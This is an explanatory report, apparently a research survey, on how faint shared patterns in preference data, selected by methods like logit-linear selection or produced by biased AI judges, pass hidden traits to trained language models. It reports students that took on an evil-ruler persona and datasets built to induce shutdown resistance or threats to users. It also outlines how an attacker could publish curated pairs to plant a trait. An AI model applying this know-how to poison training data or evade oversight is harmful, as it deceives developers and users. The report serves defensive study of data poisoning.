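# Correlated contamination in preference datasets

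## Preference data, and how small effects add up

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, with the preferred response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to write text like the chosen responses. This is one of the later stages in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers.

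Developers use preference pairs to teach a model qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, but the model can also learn other things from them. If the chosen responses are on average a little more flattering than the rejected ones, the model can become more flattering, though nobody intended it and no single pair looks wrong. In this report, "correlated contamination" means many small influences in a dataset that look harmless individually but push the trained model the same way. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. *Preference Leakage* uses "contamination" in a similar sense, for cases where the model that generates training data is related to the model that judges responses, for instance because they are the same model.

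### Where the pairs come from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic procedure, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The pairs from a single ranking were strongly correlated. When the team shuffled them into one dataset, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

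Methods of collecting preferences have since become more varied. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that labellers often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then reduce to a binary label. A slight preference and a strong one can therefore get the same label. Another method, used by the makers of the UltraFeedback dataset, is to score each response separately and pair the best one with a randomly picked lower-scoring one. With either method, "chosen" means only that a response was rated better than the one it was paired with, and both may be poor.

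A second language model can replace the human judge and assess responses against a written rubric at much lower cost. Lambert reports that many teams new to this kind of training skip human data for that reason, and that nobody outside the companies building the latest models knows what mix of human and AI judgements went into them. He also lists biases that can pass from the data into the model, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, and responses with pleasing opening words.

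### From pairs to a trained model

The older way to use the pairs goes through a reward model, a separate model that assigns a score r to each response. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Developers fit the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices the judges made. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

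Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact mathematical form, and that one can turn this form around to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Training then needs only the pairs. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for a single pair

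L = −log σ(βρ)

with

ρ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, the student, gives to response y after prompt x. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before training. The larger the constant β, the more tightly training holds the student to that copy. The symbol ρ comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026). It measures how much more the student favours the chosen response over the rejected one than it did before training, so it is zero for every pair when training begins.

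Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. How hard it does so depends on the pair. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of

βσ(−βρ)

The sigmoid factor in the DPO gradient is 0.5 at βρ = 0, about 0.27 at βρ = 1, and about 0.05 at βρ = 3. If the student has drifted toward the *rejected* response, the factor rises toward 1. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the student still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

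Small shifts in probability across a long response can produce a value of 3. With β at 0.1, a value of 3 means ρ = 30, so the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of roughly ten trillion. Probabilities multiply along a response, so log-probabilities add, and an average shift of 0.1 in log-probability per word-piece adds up to 30 over 300 word-pieces.

### Salient examples and diffuse signals

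A trait here is a behavioural tendency of a model, such as favouring an animal, flattering users or taking on a persona. A salient example is a training example that a reader or an automatic filter could identify as carrying the unwanted trait. If the trait is a fondness for owls, a pair whose chosen response praises owls is salient. A diffuse signal is a statistical pattern that is detectable across a dataset but hardly at all in any single example. Correlated contamination occurs when a diffuse signal pushes the trained model toward a trait.

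The difference matters because people mostly inspect data piece by piece. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Shetty, Syla and Li, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes with the same title as the paper by Aden-Ali and colleagues, describes the common approach as reading individual examples, or giving a small batch to another language model and asking which traits they express. Either check can miss an effect that exists only in the dataset as a whole.

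A made-up example illustrates how large the gap can be, though it isn't evidence. Suppose we could score every pair by how hard it pushes the student toward some trait, and that in clean data these scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a contaminated dataset has 10,000 pairs whose scores have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.05, plus 20 salient pairs that each score 5.

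The 10,000 faint pairs sum to about 500, about five times the salient pairs' total of 100. Random variation in the faint pairs' sum grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, because pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. The sum's standard deviation is about 100, so the sum is about five standard deviations above what would be expected by chance.

Yet a single faint pair falls on the trait's side of zero only about 52% of the time. Even for someone who could read the scores, a pair at +1 should raise the odds that the dataset is contaminated by only about 5%. If they counted which side of zero each pair fell on, they would need about 2,500 pairs before 52% was two standard errors from 50%. They would also need to know which trait to score for, and a real reader usually doesn't.

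The result depends on the numbers, of course. With 2,000 faint pairs the two groups would tie, and with fewer the salient pairs would win. (Some data-poisoning attacks, in which someone alters training data on purpose, do succeed with very few examples.)

### What DPO does to the two groups

Under DPO, a pair's push weakens as the model fits it, which the sums above ignore. The sigmoid factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, so the faint pairs initially push with a total of 250 and the salient pairs with 50, leaving out the common factor β. A large model can fit the 20 salient pairs quickly, partly by learning the trait and partly by memorising their wording. Once βρ reaches 3 for these pairs, their sigmoid factor is about 0.05 and their total push has fallen from 50 to 5, so another pass over them adds little.

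The faint pairs keep their weight longer, since a little more of the trait barely changes how well the student fits any one of them. Their weight still falls, because the student also learns other differences between their chosen and rejected responses, such as accuracy or clarity. If their average factor halved to 0.25, and the fit had nothing to do with the trait, their combined push would still be 125.

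About 48% of the faint pairs lean away from the trait, and these pairs gain weight as the student moves toward it, which also limits how far the student moves. If the trait were the only thing the student could learn, training on the faint pairs would settle where one standard deviation of the trait is worth 0.1 in reward, twice the original lean. That figure is the same for a thousand pairs or a million, because more pairs make the lean easier to tell from chance but do not make it bigger. Training on the 20 salient pairs mixed into 10,000 clean ones would settle at about 0.02.

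### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Labellers make mistakes, but if the mistakes are independent, they largely cancel out in a large dataset. The total error of N judgements grows only with the square root of N, so the average error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Shared mistakes make the total vary much more than independent ones do. If every pair of the 10,000 scores in the example had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 1,000 instead of 100. A dataset with no built-in lean would then routinely push the student hundreds of units toward or away from the trait. A total of 500 would no longer stand out from chance, but the student would still learn from it.

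Human labelling could plausibly produce such sharing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who work under stress and come to prefer immediately comforting answers. Suppose that stress affects 20% of judgements and raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points in each. The average preference for that response then rises from 50% to 53%, however many raters take part. A reward model that fits this exactly learns a reward gap of about 0.12 between the two responses.

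That effect is small, but the next stage can magnify it. By Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, training against the reward multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ). Here λ, like β in DPO, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. Their account is a hypothesis, since their inputs are illustrative and they have no direct evidence that stress shifted anyone's preference labels. But the arithmetic holds for any shared bias, whatever its cause.

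There is better evidence that more data of the same kind does not help. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies features that accompany good responses in training without making them good. It proves, for a simplified model that weighs a fixed list of features, that DPO gives such features some weight even with unlimited data. This can happen because the features are more common in preferred responses on average, as in the example above, or because they correlate with a feature that does matter, which the paper calls leakage. If accurate answers also tend to be formal, some of the weight that should go to accuracy goes to formality.

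Their experiments support the same conclusion. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, describes training a neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and then testing it on cases where the misleading correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25% at every dataset size. A small language model that chose between hotels scored 92% on familiar cases and 64% on reversed ones. However, the correlation between the irrelevant features and true value in the hotel data was 0.99, so this result doesn't show how weak a pattern can be and still change a model's behavior.

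### What the illustration assumes

The 10,000-pair example assumes that effects add. In real training, this is at best an approximation that holds while the changes are small. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Selective Tie Learning* for ties, which are extra training pairs whose two responses are equally good. The effects of separate ties add up only to first order, and the effects of two similar ties overlap because training on one leaves less for the other to correct. A thousand faint pairs that lean toward a trait in the same way may likewise have less than a thousand times the effect of one.

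By giving each pair a single score, the example also assumes that the pairs share a direction, so that a pair about cooking and a pair about tax law can move the student along the same line. Shetty and colleagues picture each example as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and training as a move along the sum of the arrows. If each arrow tilts slightly toward the trait and otherwise points in an arbitrary direction, the tilts add up while the rest largely cancels. They say this picture depends on a working hypothesis that the arrows stay roughly fixed while the model trains. Aden-Ali and colleagues build their log-linear theory of language models on the same idea. If the small effects instead pointed in thousands of unrelated directions, their sum would be little more than noise, and the 20 salient pairs would decide the outcome. Experiments on real models have tested both assumptions,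 and the results do not all agree.

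## Ordinary preference pairs selected to teach an unrelated trait

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on real preference data without writing any new text. They used a method they call logit-linear selection (LLS) to pick the few per cent of pairs in a public dataset that best suited a chosen trait, then trained a student model on those pairs alone. Depending on the trait, the students mentioned elephants in budgeting advice, answered English questions in Spanish, or talked like despots.

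### How LLS scores and selects pairs

The trait enters as a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. For owls, it told the model that owls were its favourite animal and that it brought them up in everything it wrote. A teacher model then goes through the dataset. It writes nothing itself, and only computes how probable the two existing responses are, with the system prompt and without it. The score of a pair is

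w = [log π_T(y_w | s, x) − log π_T(y_l | s, x)] − [log π_T(y_w | x) − log π_T(y_l | x)]

where π_T is the teacher's probability and s is the system prompt. As before, x is the user's prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The first bracket measures how much the teacher favours the chosen response under the system prompt, and the second how much it favours that response anyway. The difference is the shift that the system prompt causes.

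In an invented example, the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 without the system prompt and the rejected one has −42, a lead of 2. The owl prompt makes both responses less likely, at −45 and −49, but the lead grows to 4. The pair's score is the increase in the lead, which is 2. Neither response has to mention an owl; the chosen one only has to suit an owl-lover slightly better, perhaps because it is more playful.

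A response can have a large shift just because it is long, so LLS divides the score by the total number of tokens (word-pieces) in the two responses. It discards pairs that score zero or less and keeps the top 5% or 10% of the rest, depending on the experiment. The student then trains on the selected pairs, with their original labels, using DPO and no system prompt.

This score is closely related to ρ, the quantity that DPO raises. Before the division by length, w is exactly the value that ρ would take if someone gave the teacher the system prompt instead of training it. So if the teacher and the student start out as the same model, the student would raise ρ on every selected pair and lower the loss by behaving as if it had the system prompt. The student could also lower the loss by memorising the chosen responses or picking up something else they have in common.

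### The structure of log-probabilities

Aden-Ali and colleagues use an earlier finding to explain why students take on the trait. The finding concerns a hypothetical table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible pair of user prompt and response. Each cell holds the log-probability that a model gives to that response under that system prompt. Fellow researchers Golowich, Liu and Shetty studied such tables for a range of language models, and Shetty summarises their results in his talk slides, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*.

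The tables have approximately low rank, meaning that every row is close to a weighted sum of the same limited set of basic rows. About 10,000 basic rows capture most of the structure, and adding more keeps reducing the error, following a power law. Untrained models lack this pattern, which emerges during the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

Low rank has a convenient consequence. One can describe each system prompt by a list of d numbers, ψ(s), and each prompt and response by another list of d numbers, φ(x, y), so that

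log π(y | s, x) ≈ ⟨ψ(s), φ(x, y)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Aden-Ali and colleagues call this property log-linearity. If ∅ stands for having no system prompt, the score of a pair, before the division by length, becomes

w ≈ ⟨ψ(s) − ψ(∅), φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)⟩

The left-hand list is the direction in which the system prompt moves the model, and it is the same for every pair in the dataset. The right-hand list is specific to each pair, and the score is high if it points in the same direction as the left-hand list. The left-hand direction is the shared direction assumed in the previous section's sums.

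The theory also relies on the working hypothesis from the previous section that the arrows stay roughly fixed during training, which here means that φ stays fixed and only ψ changes. The student trains without a system prompt, so training changes ψ(∅), the model's default state. Training on the selected pairs then means finding a change in ψ(∅) that lines up with their right-hand lists. The change from ψ(∅) to ψ(s) already lines up with those lists, because LLS selected the pairs on that basis.

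To test how well real models fit this picture, the researchers filled in a 2,000 by 2,000 table for several models, using system prompts that gave the model small personal details, such as a habit of collecting matchbooks. The table showed the expected power law, but they concede that this falls short of their definition, which requires a small error in every cell. They also compared the φ lists of different models and found much more overlap than chance would produce, but near-complete agreement in only a few directions. Their evidence that φ stays fixed during training is less direct, since it rests on this similarity between models.

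### What the theorem covers

Aden-Ali and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where the teacher is the same model as the untrained student. For each selected pair, take two numbers: how far training moved the student's preference between the responses, and how far the system prompt would have moved it. The theorem guarantees a positive correlation between the two across the selected pairs. If no selected score is more than C times another, the correlation is at least

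1 / (10 C^1.5)

For C = 2, that is about 0.035, so the guarantee is weak. It also holds only under conditions that matter for the question of faint signals.

The theorem requires the student to get very close to the lowest possible loss. For C = 2, the average loss must be at most 1/8,000, whereas DPO starts at about 0.69. βρ would have to reach about 9 for a typical pair. With β at 0.04, the value in the animal experiment, ρ would have to be about 225, which is an average log-probability shift of 3.5 per token across two 32-token responses. A single pass over the data is unlikely to produce a shift that large.

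The scores must also exceed the error in the inner-product approximation by a factor of more than 20C², or 80 for C = 2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a dataset in which each pair's signal is too small to distinguish from that error and only the total is visible. It also requires the pairs to be spread over many directions, so that no small group dominates any of them. The researchers note that this usually holds with at least 2d pairs, or about 20,000 if d is about 10,000.

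The theorem also does not prove that the student will display the trait, because it covers only preferences between responses in the selected pairs. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue informally that the effect should extend to new questions. They reason that the selected pairs cover the relevant directions, so answers favoured by the system prompt should become more likely in general. They prove nothing about a teacher and a student that start as different models. The evidence that the trait transfers therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

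### Students that mention owls

All the experiments used tulu2.5, a public preference dataset from the Allen Institute for AI for training helpful assistants. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. They used an adapter rank of 64, which determines the number of added weights.

They began with ten animals. For each, they removed every pair in which the prompt or either response mentioned the animal, cut all responses to 32 tokens, and kept the top 5% of positively scored pairs, about 70,000 in all. After training the student for one pass over these pairs, they asked it ten general questions, 100 times each, on subjects such as remote work, mindfulness and opportunity cost. They counted how many of the 1,000 answers mentioned the animal.

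Before training, the student almost never mentioned the animal. When OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the same institute, was both teacher and student, training often raised the rate close to that of the untrained model with the system prompt. One student, asked about budgeting, compared large unexpected bills to "little elephant friends" lurking in the bushes. With OLMo2-7B as the teacher and either Qwen3-8B or rnj-1-Instruct as the student, the increase was smaller but still statistically significant for many animals. In other runs, a teacher with one billion parameters affected much larger students.

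In a separate test, the researchers took 500 random pairs from the whole dataset and correlated how far training had shifted the student's preference on each with how far the system prompt would have shifted it. With OLMo2-1B as both teacher and student, the correlations for the ten animals ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, so the system prompt's effect accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variation in the student's shifts. When Qwen3-8B selected the training pairs for the same student, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

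The behaviour followed the same pattern. The students mentioned the target animal in 29.9% of their answers when the teacher was OLMo and in 3.2% when it was Qwen. The effect transferred between model families, but at about a tenth of the strength.

The animal filter removed the animal's name but not things associated with it, so a pair that favours a response about birds or forests could still be in the owl set. The researchers also didn't report training a student on randomly chosen pairs for comparison here, though ordinary preference training is unlikely to make a model mention elephants in budgeting advice.

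### Students that answer in another language

In the next experiment, the system prompt described an expert translator who answers every prompt in one particular language. The other settings were the same as in the animal experiment. To keep the language out of the data, the researchers ran fastText, an automatic language identifier, on each prompt and response. They dropped a pair if any of its texts came out as 5% or more in the target language.

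Students often learned to answer the English questions in that language. The effect was clearest in OLMo2-7B, the same model as the teacher, and in Qwen3-8B, and less consistent in rnj-1-Instruct. Switching languages is a larger change than occasionally mentioning an owl, and it transferred between model families better than the animal traits had.

How surprising the result is depends on whether the data included other non-English languages. The paper describes removing only text in the target language, while Shetty's slides describe restricting the data to English. If only the target language was removed, a set selected for Spanish could contain pairs whose chosen response is in Portuguese or Italian. A reader would notice such pairs, and they would teach the model fairly directly not to answer in English.

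When the teacher and the student were different models, the results were also unstable. The share of text in the target language swung up and down during training, and later the student often repeated itself in loops. Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect that the teacher's direction for the trait only loosely matches the student's, so a student pushed along it for long enough drifts into a nearby region where it writes nonsense. To avoid counting gibberish as Spanish, they left out sentences made up mostly of characters that aren't letters of the target alphabet and sentences that the language identifier was unsure about. The animal counts required only that the animal's name appear, so a looping answer containing the word "owl" would have counted.

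### Students that talk like an evil ruler

The third system prompt cast the model as an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. OLMo2-1B, the small model, selected the pairs, and the students were rnj-1-Instruct, Gemma-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct. The researchers started with 660,355 pairs from four parts of tulu2.5, cut every response to 20 tokens, and kept the top 10% of the pairs with positive scores. Each student trained for eight passes on the resulting 28,361 pairs.

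This time there was a proper control, a student trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The researchers asked every model how it would handle challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom, and had GPT-5 mini classify the answers. The untrained students and the controls gave benign answers that mentioned the rule of law and individual rights. The students trained on the selected pairs gave evil answers about as often as, or more often than, the untrained models with the system prompt. For example, one promised to execute anyone who questioned its rule.

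Some of these comparisons make the method look more effective than it is. The system-prompted models sometimes refused to answer because of their safety training, which lowered their rates. The reported figures are also the highest among 11 checkpoints in each run. The effect also depended on the question. When the models were asked whether to build a hospital or a weapons factory, only OLMo3-7B was significantly more evil than the benign controls.

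The paper describes filters for animal names and languages, but none for cruel or domineering content in this experiment. One of the four sources, HH-RLHF, includes comparisons of answers to harmful requests. Some of the 28,361 pairs may therefore have chosen responses that already sound a little like a tyrant.

### The effect of cutting responses short

Aden-Ali and colleagues trained on only the first 20 or 32 tokens of each response because their tests needed only short answers. They acknowledge that this is unusual, but expect similar effects with full responses because the theory doesn't depend on truncation. However, when they tried several lengths for the evil ruler, including full responses, the most striking transfer came with shorter ones.

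There are plausible reasons for that, though they are guesses. Tone and persona tend to show in the opening words, and LLS averages the shift over all the tokens, so a strong effect in the first sentence of a long response would be diluted. (In the evil-ruler experiment every response originally had at least 20 tokens, so all were the same length after the cut and dividing by length didn't affect the ranking.) The cut may also separate the text from the judgement about it. Someone who preferred an answer for its correct conclusion had no particular view of its first 20 tokens, and a pair of fragments leaves the student less to learn about quality and relatively more about style. Whatever the explanation, the result means that the largest published effects come from data that looks unlike a normal preference dataset.

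### How faint the selected pairs are

Aden-Ali and colleagues describe LLS as adding up "extremely small correlations." The animal and language filters support this description of the pairs' meaning, with the reservations above. But it doesn't fit their scores, because LLS selects pairs with extreme scores.

If the scores in a dataset follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The actual selection was stricter because the fraction applied only to pairs with positive scores. The evil-ruler set is 4.3% of the input pairs, and the top 4.3% of a normal distribution average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. In the animal experiment, if about half of all pairs scored above zero, the selected pairs are the top 2.5% and average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

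The faint pairs in the previous section's illustration had a mean of 0.05 standard deviations, about a fortieth of the mean here. Nearly half of those pairs leaned away from the trait, while none of the pairs here do, by the teacher's scores.

Both descriptions can be right because the space has so many dimensions. In their conference slides, Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of about 10,000 dimensions. Two arrows that point in random directions in such a space are almost always nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 at a right angle, has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the preference pairs were random arrows of equal length, a pair 2.1 standard deviations out would have a cosine of 0.021 with the trait's direction, so on its own it would have almost nothing to do with the trait.

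Adding up 28,361 such arrows gives about 600 arrow-lengths along the trait's direction and about 170 in all other directions combined, so the trait dominates. For 10,000 pairs with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations, the same calculation gives 5 along the trait's direction and 100 elsewhere. A student trained on those pairs would still move toward the trait, but most of what it learned would be unrelated. Real arrows are not so evenly spread, which may be one reason the measured correlations were around 0.5 and not close to 1.

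Standard deviations also measure how unusual a pair is, not the absolute size of its effect. If a system prompt hardly changed the teacher's preferences, even the most extreme pairs would have small scores.

These experiments confirm part of the account in the previous section. Many pairs on unrelated subjects can share a direction, and their combined effect is large enough to change how a model behaves. The experiments don't show how small each pair's contribution can be, because LLS leaves out the weakly scored pairs. The shared direction is also strong enough to recover from the set as a whole. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reliably detected the system prompt behind subsets that LLS had selected.

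### Adapter rank and the strength of the penalty

Transfer also depends on how freely training can change the student's weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on LLS pairs with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and excluded any setting that made the student's open-ended answers incoherent, which makes it less likely that degenerate text explains the transfer.

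Wherever the trait came through, low-rank adapters passed it on more strongly than full fine-tuning. Across the different ranks, transfer fell as the rank rose for some traits and datasets, and stayed about level for others. An earlier experiment by members of the same group had pointed the other way. With owls and a one-billion-parameter OLMo student, transfer grew with the adapter's rank. But that increase appeared only in open-ended answers, and not when the student had to name its favourite animal in one word. The later work covers more traits and datasets, so it's the better guide, and a general rule that higher ranks pick up more from selected pairs looks doubtful. (For students trained on number lists, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had reported that transfer peaks at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues found that it falls steadily once the learning rate suits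 each rank.)

They also varied β, the constant that controls how close a DPO student stays to its reference model. On 15,000 pairs selected from SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit, a larger β produced more transfer at every rank they tried, and a small β produced none. One might have expected the reverse, since a larger β keeps the student closer to its starting point and so leaves it less room to acquire the trait.

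Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints of this kind favour simple solutions, and that the trait is one such solution. A student with plenty of freedom can fit each pair through its particular wording, but a more constrained student has to rely on what thousands of pairs have in common, and LLS selects pairs that share the trait. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, though it fits the idea that training mostly moves a single list of numbers, ψ(∅). In practice, a developer can't count on a small adapter or a strong penalty to keep such a trait out.

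### Producing such datasets by the thousand

LLS is one of several ways to build a dataset with a hidden effect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) set out to automate the search for such datasets. They wanted each one to bring out a chosen behaviour after fine-tuning, look like normal training data, and give a reader no hint of the result. Their eight target behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed, threatening the user and talking like someone from the nineteenth century.

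Each dataset had about 150 prompts, each with a single response rather than a preference pair. The researchers produced candidate datasets in four ways. The first was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised descriptions of datasets and kept the ones that worked best. The second used reinforcement learning to train a generator to rewrite the responses in real data. The other two came from earlier work. In one, a teacher with the trait wrote innocuous answers, and the other was a version of LLS for single responses. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on every candidate. Stronger models that had played no part in the search then judged the results.

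Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. Of these, 72% had a detectable effect on all five of the other models trained on them. Datasets whose effects were hardest to predict were less likely to work on every model. When none of three AI judges could match a dataset to its target behaviour, it worked on all five models 53% of the time, compared with 84% when all three judges were right.

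They also asked machine-learning researchers to guess the effects of 64 of the datasets from a list of eight behaviours. Many datasets induced more than one behaviour, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of cases. The best AI judge was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of these datasets happened to induce. When only the behaviour each dataset was built to induce counted as correct, the participants scored 21% and the AI judge 57%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

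The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. With only 150 examples in a dataset, each one has to contribute far more than a pair among tens of thousands does. Experts still mostly failed to see what the set would do, so a careful reader can miss a hidden effect even when it isn't spread thinly over a huge dataset.

LLS did poorly in this search. It produced one dataset for each of the eight behaviours, and only four passed the final check. Ye and colleagues had expected this, because the inventors of LLS designed it for preference pairs. In their slides, Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that the responses in an ordinary instruction dataset tend to point toward some other shared behaviour, which limits what selection can achieve, while the differences between chosen and rejected responses cover a wider range of directions. Ye and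 colleagues' result fits that explanation, but the number of examples could also explain it, since they had LLS pick about 150 and the original experiments used at least 28,000.

### Whether such a subset could arise by accident

Aden-Ali and colleagues show that an ordinary dataset contains a subset that teaches a given trait. It also contains subsets that teach other traits, so readers can infer little about what the whole dataset teaches from the presence of an owl subset. In the evil-ruler experiment, only about 43% of the original pairs had positive scores, so by that count the full dataset leaned slightly away from the persona.

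Random sampling would not produce one of these subsets. The average score of 28,361 randomly drawn pairs would typically lie within about 0.006 standard deviations of the dataset's average, and the average for the selected pairs is about 350 times as far away. Consistent with this, students trained on random pairs never took on the persona to a comparable degree.

Planting a trait would be easy by comparison. An attacker would need a small open model to compute the scores, and could then publish the chosen pairs as a curated dataset, with every response genuine and every label unchanged. The weaker results across model families suggest that the attacker would benefit from knowing which model the victim will train.

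For this to happen by accident, something in normal data production would have to favour the same kind of pair repeatedly. Ye and colleagues' large collection doesn't show how often this happens, because an automated search optimised those datasets for their effects. They do cite one real case, in which Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. In preference data, a likely source is the judge. If a biased language model decides which response wins, its labels favour a trait that nobody chose. The effect on each pair would probably be much weaker than the two standard deviations that LLS selects for, but it would extend across the entire dataset.

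## A biased judge that passes on a preference through its choices

A language model that labels preference pairs writes none of the text the student learns from. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge's choices alone can pass on a fondness for an animal when the responses are lists of numbers. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

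### How the judge builds a pair

The student has no planted preference. It gets a prompt such as a request to continue 796, 689, 494 with up to ten more numbers, and writes five lists. The judge computes the log-probability of each list twice. The first time, its system prompt says that it loves cats, for example, and thinks about them all the time. The second time, the system prompt says only that it is a helpful assistant. The score of a list y is the difference

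Δ(y) = log π_J(y | s, x) − log π_J(y | s₀, x)

where π_J is the judge's probability, s the cat prompt and s₀ the neutral one. For the main results, x was simply the instruction "Produce numbers", which replaced the student's original prompt. The list with the highest score becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

The gap between those two scores is the LLS score from the previous section, except that it isn't divided by length and uses a neutral system prompt instead of none. Here, though, the judge creates both the pair and the label. The gaps are also fairly large. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five lists differ on average by about 1.6 of the standard deviations used for LLS, which is somewhat less than the gap in the pairs that LLS selected.

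Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on the pairs as labelled (the normal condition) and another with the chosen and rejected labels swapped (the swapped condition). If the labels carry the preference, the first student's preference for cats should increase and the second's should decrease.

A third student served as the control. With two neutral system prompts every score would be zero, so for this student the judge chose the most probable list and rejected the least probable. This makes the control an imperfect baseline, because it learns to write more typical lists, which could shift its animal preferences. The gap between the normal and swapped students is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the control.

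### Results by animal and method

The researchers then asked each student, in 50 different wordings, to pick its favourite from five animals. In the table, the first number is the normal student's shift toward the target animal relative to the control, and the second is the swapped student's. Fine-tuning here means training on only the preferred list, or only the dispreferred list in the swapped condition.

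| Target animal | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 / −0.32 | +5.47 / −7.87 | +2.13 / −4.44 |
| Lion | +1.98 / −0.28 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +8.01 / −4.12 |
| Panda | +1.04 / −0.31 | +0.29 / −1.07 | +4.47 / −0.01 |

The paper's tables give no unit, but its method section says that the measurements are normalised log-probabilities of the answer options. If so, +9.51 for the lion would mean that its probability grew about 13,500-fold. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the control student would then typically have given the lion less than a 0.01% chance. That is hard to believe, because the researchers picked these animals because the judge, which is the same model, already had a measurable preference for them. The unit is more likely percentage points of probability, which would mean that the normal student became 5.47 points more likely to pick the cat.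 The project page by Magistrali and colleagues also uses "points", but it describes a related chart in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The signs and relative sizes of the shifts are therefore safer to use than their absolute sizes.

All 18 shifts have the expected sign. Under DPO, the gap between the normal and swapped students was 13.34 for the cat and 13.24 for the lion. Both gaps are larger than the shifts of 6.52 and 1.40 measured in students from the original number-list experiments, where a biased teacher writes the lists itself.

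The preference for pandas barely transferred under DPO. The normal student gave the panda a higher probability than the swapped student did on 52% of the questions, which is no better than chance, compared with 82% for the cat and 96% for the lion. But the panda preference transferred when a biased teacher wrote the lists (+4.64), and plain fine-tuning on the judge's choices produced a small but fairly consistent effect, with the normal student ahead on 84% of questions. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the strength of the judge's existing preference matters, but leave the question open. The DPO runs could use up to 30,000 examples and the fine-tuning runs only 10,000, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

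The paper's margins of error match the sampling error of 50 questions. They don't measure how much the results would change if the students were retrained, which could matter a good deal for an effect this uneven.

In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists, the judge scored them, and training continued in the same direction. Under fine-tuning, the gap grew from 1.22 to 1.92 for the cat and from 2.26 to 3.72 for the lion. Under DPO, it shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for the cat, from 13.24 to 9.58 for the lion, and from 1.36 to 0.18 for the panda. The claim in the paper's abstract that the traits strengthen over such rounds therefore holds only for fine-tuning.

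### One bit per pair, or four

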